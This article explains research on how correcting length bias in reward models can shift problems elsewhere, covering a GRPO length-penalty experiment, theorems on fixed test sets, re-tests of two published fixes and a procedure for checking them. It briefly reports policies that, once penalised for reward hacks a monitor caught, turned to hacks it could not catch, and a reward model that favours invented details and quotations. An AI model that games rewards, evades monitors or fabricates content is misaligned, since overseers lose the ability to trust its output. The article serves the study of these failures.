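| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The control runs, at λ = 0, used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps as the others, and they did not change accuracy or confidence. The penalty must therefore have caused the changes at λ = 8.

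Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4 the changes are too small to be clear. Sycophancy did not change significantly. When a user challenged a correct answer, the policies gave it up 58% of the time at λ = 0 and 60% at λ = 8.

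### Why shorter replies might sound surer

The researchers base their explanation on evidence that language models write more when unsure, because they hedge and qualify. Shorter replies therefore tend to sound more confident, and a length penalty favours them. The reward model is unlikely to counteract this, since Fein and colleagues found that it gave lower scores to answers with a phrase of doubt.

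The reweighting formula shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that follow bell curves in the starting model's replies, and measure each feature in standard deviations. If a fix removes a points of reward per standard deviation of length, then

change in average confidence = −ρ × a / β

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's replies. With ρ = −0.3 and a equal to 2β, confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations. The same formula applies to quality. If longer replies tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2, quality falls by 0.4.

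This account fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Dropping "I think" from an answer doesn't change which fact the answer names, so something else must have made the policies wrong more often. One possibility is fabrication. An audit by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that the same reward model favours invented supporting details and made-up quotations attributed to named officials. Nobody has checked whether the penalised policies produced more of these.

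The policy could also have scored lower on TriviaQA because it declined more questions, without being misled about any fact. The researchers did not count refusals. They argue that an increase is unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence figures could not explain the drop in accuracy, but that reason rules out a different explanation and doesn't show whether refusals increased.

The experiment also penalised a problem that the policy barely had. Without the penalty, replies grew by only 12 tokens on average, although a cap of 256 tokens during training may have limited this growth. A milder penalty on a chatbot that does pad its answers might do less harm. Nobody rated the chat replies, so the only evidence of lower quality comes from trivia questions, which were not part of the training.

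There seems to be no direct replication so far. The closest evidence is a study by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite. Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty while training three models of seven or eight billion parameters with PPO. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models refused too often. They did not compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

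### The possible outcomes of a fix

Lamparth and colleagues describe such results by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any artifact changed other than the one the fix targeted.

| True quality | Other artifacts stay the same | Another artifact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
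| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty at λ = 8 is classed as harmful substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell. A penalty would overcorrect if, for example, it made a chatbot leave necessary steps out of its instructions without affecting its tone.

A fix is easiest to mistake for a full success when it improves the chatbot but also introduces a new habit. Because the chatbot has improved, the developer has little reason to look for the habit, and the next round of training may amplify it.

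### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench. A typical fix estimates how much the score depends on length in some set of replies and subtracts that amount. If developers test the fix on the same set, the subtraction guarantees that they will find no dependence. But training moves the policy towards replies that may be rare in the set or missing from it, and in those replies length may relate differently to confidence and quality.

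Lamparth and colleagues prove that, because of this gap, a score that depends only on the fixed set can be the same whether a fix succeeds or fails. Their first theorem covers all such scores, including accuracy, win rates and correlations. For any strength of the KL penalty, there are four starting models for which the same fix leads to different outcomes, one each of success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection, but every such score is identical across the four. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of each reply in the set.

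The proof is a worked example. Describe each reply by its length, confidence and quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model adds up the three numbers, although only quality matters, and the fix removes length from the sum. In the fixed test set the three features are uncorrelated. In the starting model's own replies, length may be correlated with the other two. With β = 1, the formula above gives these results:

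| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test set, reward model and fix. Any score calculated from them must also be the same in every row, because the calculation doesn't use the starting model.

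In the two middle cases, the published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 with confidence, which makes confidence fall. The paper's definition counts a change in either direction as substitution, but a drop in unearned confidence hardly shows that a bias has moved. The table uses −0.5 instead, which makes confidence rise and leaves the proof valid.

Under the second theorem, developers can always identify the outcome if they know how true quality and every other listed artifact changed between the two trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure.

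Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. Such changes make the KL penalty stronger or weaker relative to the reward, unless GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation.

The first theorem shows only that test scores can mislead. Xueru Wen and colleagues, whose study Lamparth and colleagues cite, trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO. A fixed test set is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a particular fix worked.

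Developers can also partly get around the theorem by taking the test replies from the starting model and using the reweighting formula to estimate how often the trained policy would write each one. The estimate becomes unreliable once the policy often writes replies that the starting model rarely writes.

### Two published fixes under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The first, from that same paper, removes a length direction from the activations. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many replies, then subtracts the curve's value from each score.

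A Llama model with one billion parameters wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and each reward model, with and without each fix, selected the reply it scored highest. Over all replies to the AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only replies to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

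In the table, a win rate above 50% means that length-corrected GPT-4-style judging favoured the replies selected with the fix over those selected without it.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, no fix | With calibration | With direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama, 8 billion | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
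| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the preference of all three Skywork models, from longer replies to shorter ones. This can happen when the overall trend comes from differences between prompts. Suppose tutorial requests get long replies with high scores and simple factual questions get short replies with low scores, but length does not affect the scores of replies to the same prompt. The fitted curve still slopes upwards, so subtracting it penalises the longer replies to every prompt. ODIN's near-zero correlation with length had the same weakness.

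On the GSM8K school maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favouring longer replies. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen Institute model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

The correlations predict the win rates poorly. Removing the length direction almost eliminated the Allen Institute model's correlation, yet produced the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the strongest reversal under calibration and still improved slightly. Reducing a reward model's dependence on length, even within prompts, doesn't guarantee better selections.

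Calibration has also done well elsewhere. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. It also reports better chatbots after DPO, with gains in AlpacaEval win rate that Lamparth and colleagues put at about 7 to 9.5 points. In the re-test, which used the method's standard settings without tuning them for each reward model, calibration changed win rates by at most 1.8 points. The re-test measured no artifact other than length, so it shows that a correction can look successful and still fail, but not that the bias moved elsewhere.

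### What 30 papers measured

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success:

- In five works, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes only from the re-test above.
- Twelve others reported better results from trained policies or best-of-N selection, but did not track a sufficient list of other artifacts.
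- The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect of the fix on a policy's quality.

A few papers tracked length or refusals. None measured the policy's confidence, which is what changed in the GRPO experiment.

ODIN's developers found that it produced better replies at equal length, but the survey also includes results from two other teams that could not confirm an advantage. In one comparison, the judge preferred the ODIN policy 28% of the time and the ordinary policy 31%, although the ODIN replies were shorter. In the other, the ODIN policy's win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy, but the ODIN policy had also fallen below its own starting model, so its training may have failed.

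The "none of 30" result is less harsh than it sounds, because most of these papers appeared before the standard existed and missing measurements don't show that a fix failed. The GRPO experiment itself doesn't follow all of the paper's recommendations, which include using a second starting model.

### A procedure for checking a fix

The recommendations amount to six steps:

1. Train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, from the same starting model. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper substitute.
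2. Compare the quality of their replies with a measure that is independent of the reward.
3. Compare other artifacts in the same replies, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the fix.
5. Repeat the test with a starting model from another family, and fit the fix on data from a different source, such as human labels instead of an LLM judge's.
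6. If quality falls, try the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information.

The second step is the hardest, because developers who had a cheap and reliable measure of quality could train on it directly. They can still use a more expensive measure for a final check, such as expert ratings of a few hundred replies. The choice of measure matters, because a developer who had tested the length-penalised policies only on MMLU would have found no harm.

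The result also depends on the list of artifacts in the third step. A clean result shows only that no listed artifact changed, and the policy may exploit one that nobody listed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem outside style. Policies penalised for the reward hacks that a monitor could detect ended up with a high rate of hacks that it could not.

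Testing more features brings more false alarms. With ten unrelated features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. Their method also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on half its questions and less confident on the other half.

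Data on which artifacts occur together can help developers choose the list. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery. However, the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable link to reply length, and the GRPO runs showed no clear change in sycophancy. In their conference abstract, Lamparth and colleagues had made the stronger claim that the link reversed direction when human and machine judges disagreed.

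### Length penalties with milder side effects

Some length penalties do much less damage. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a forum post by Luc Feron and a co-author, describes a penalty that applies only to correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it answers, on maths problems with this reward:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a reply is longer than the average correct reply in its group. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.8, and a very long correct answer gets about 0.6. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, so a policy can't gain by giving a shorter answer that is wrong.

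Accuracy on a 2025 maths competition held up as replies became shorter. In ordinary chat, the rates of invented facts and missing information did not change. But the policy took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text with one error, it was right 84% of the time, down from 94% before training. In half the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. Telling it to think step by step brought back the slower method.

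Training with the penalty also had a welcome side effect on multiple-choice questions that included a hint. When the hint had changed the model's answer, the model's reasoning more often cited the hint as a reason for that answer. An earlier paper reported the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, even if the reasoning went on to dismiss it.

A length penalty can also redirect growth usefully. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote ever longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it. Developers can shorten answers only so far, because *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

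These experiments differ from the GRPO run on chat prompts in several ways, so they don't isolate what made the penalty safer. Making the penalty depend on correctness is a plausible reason for Feron's milder results, but it requires checking each answer, and developers have no reference answers for most chatbot requests.
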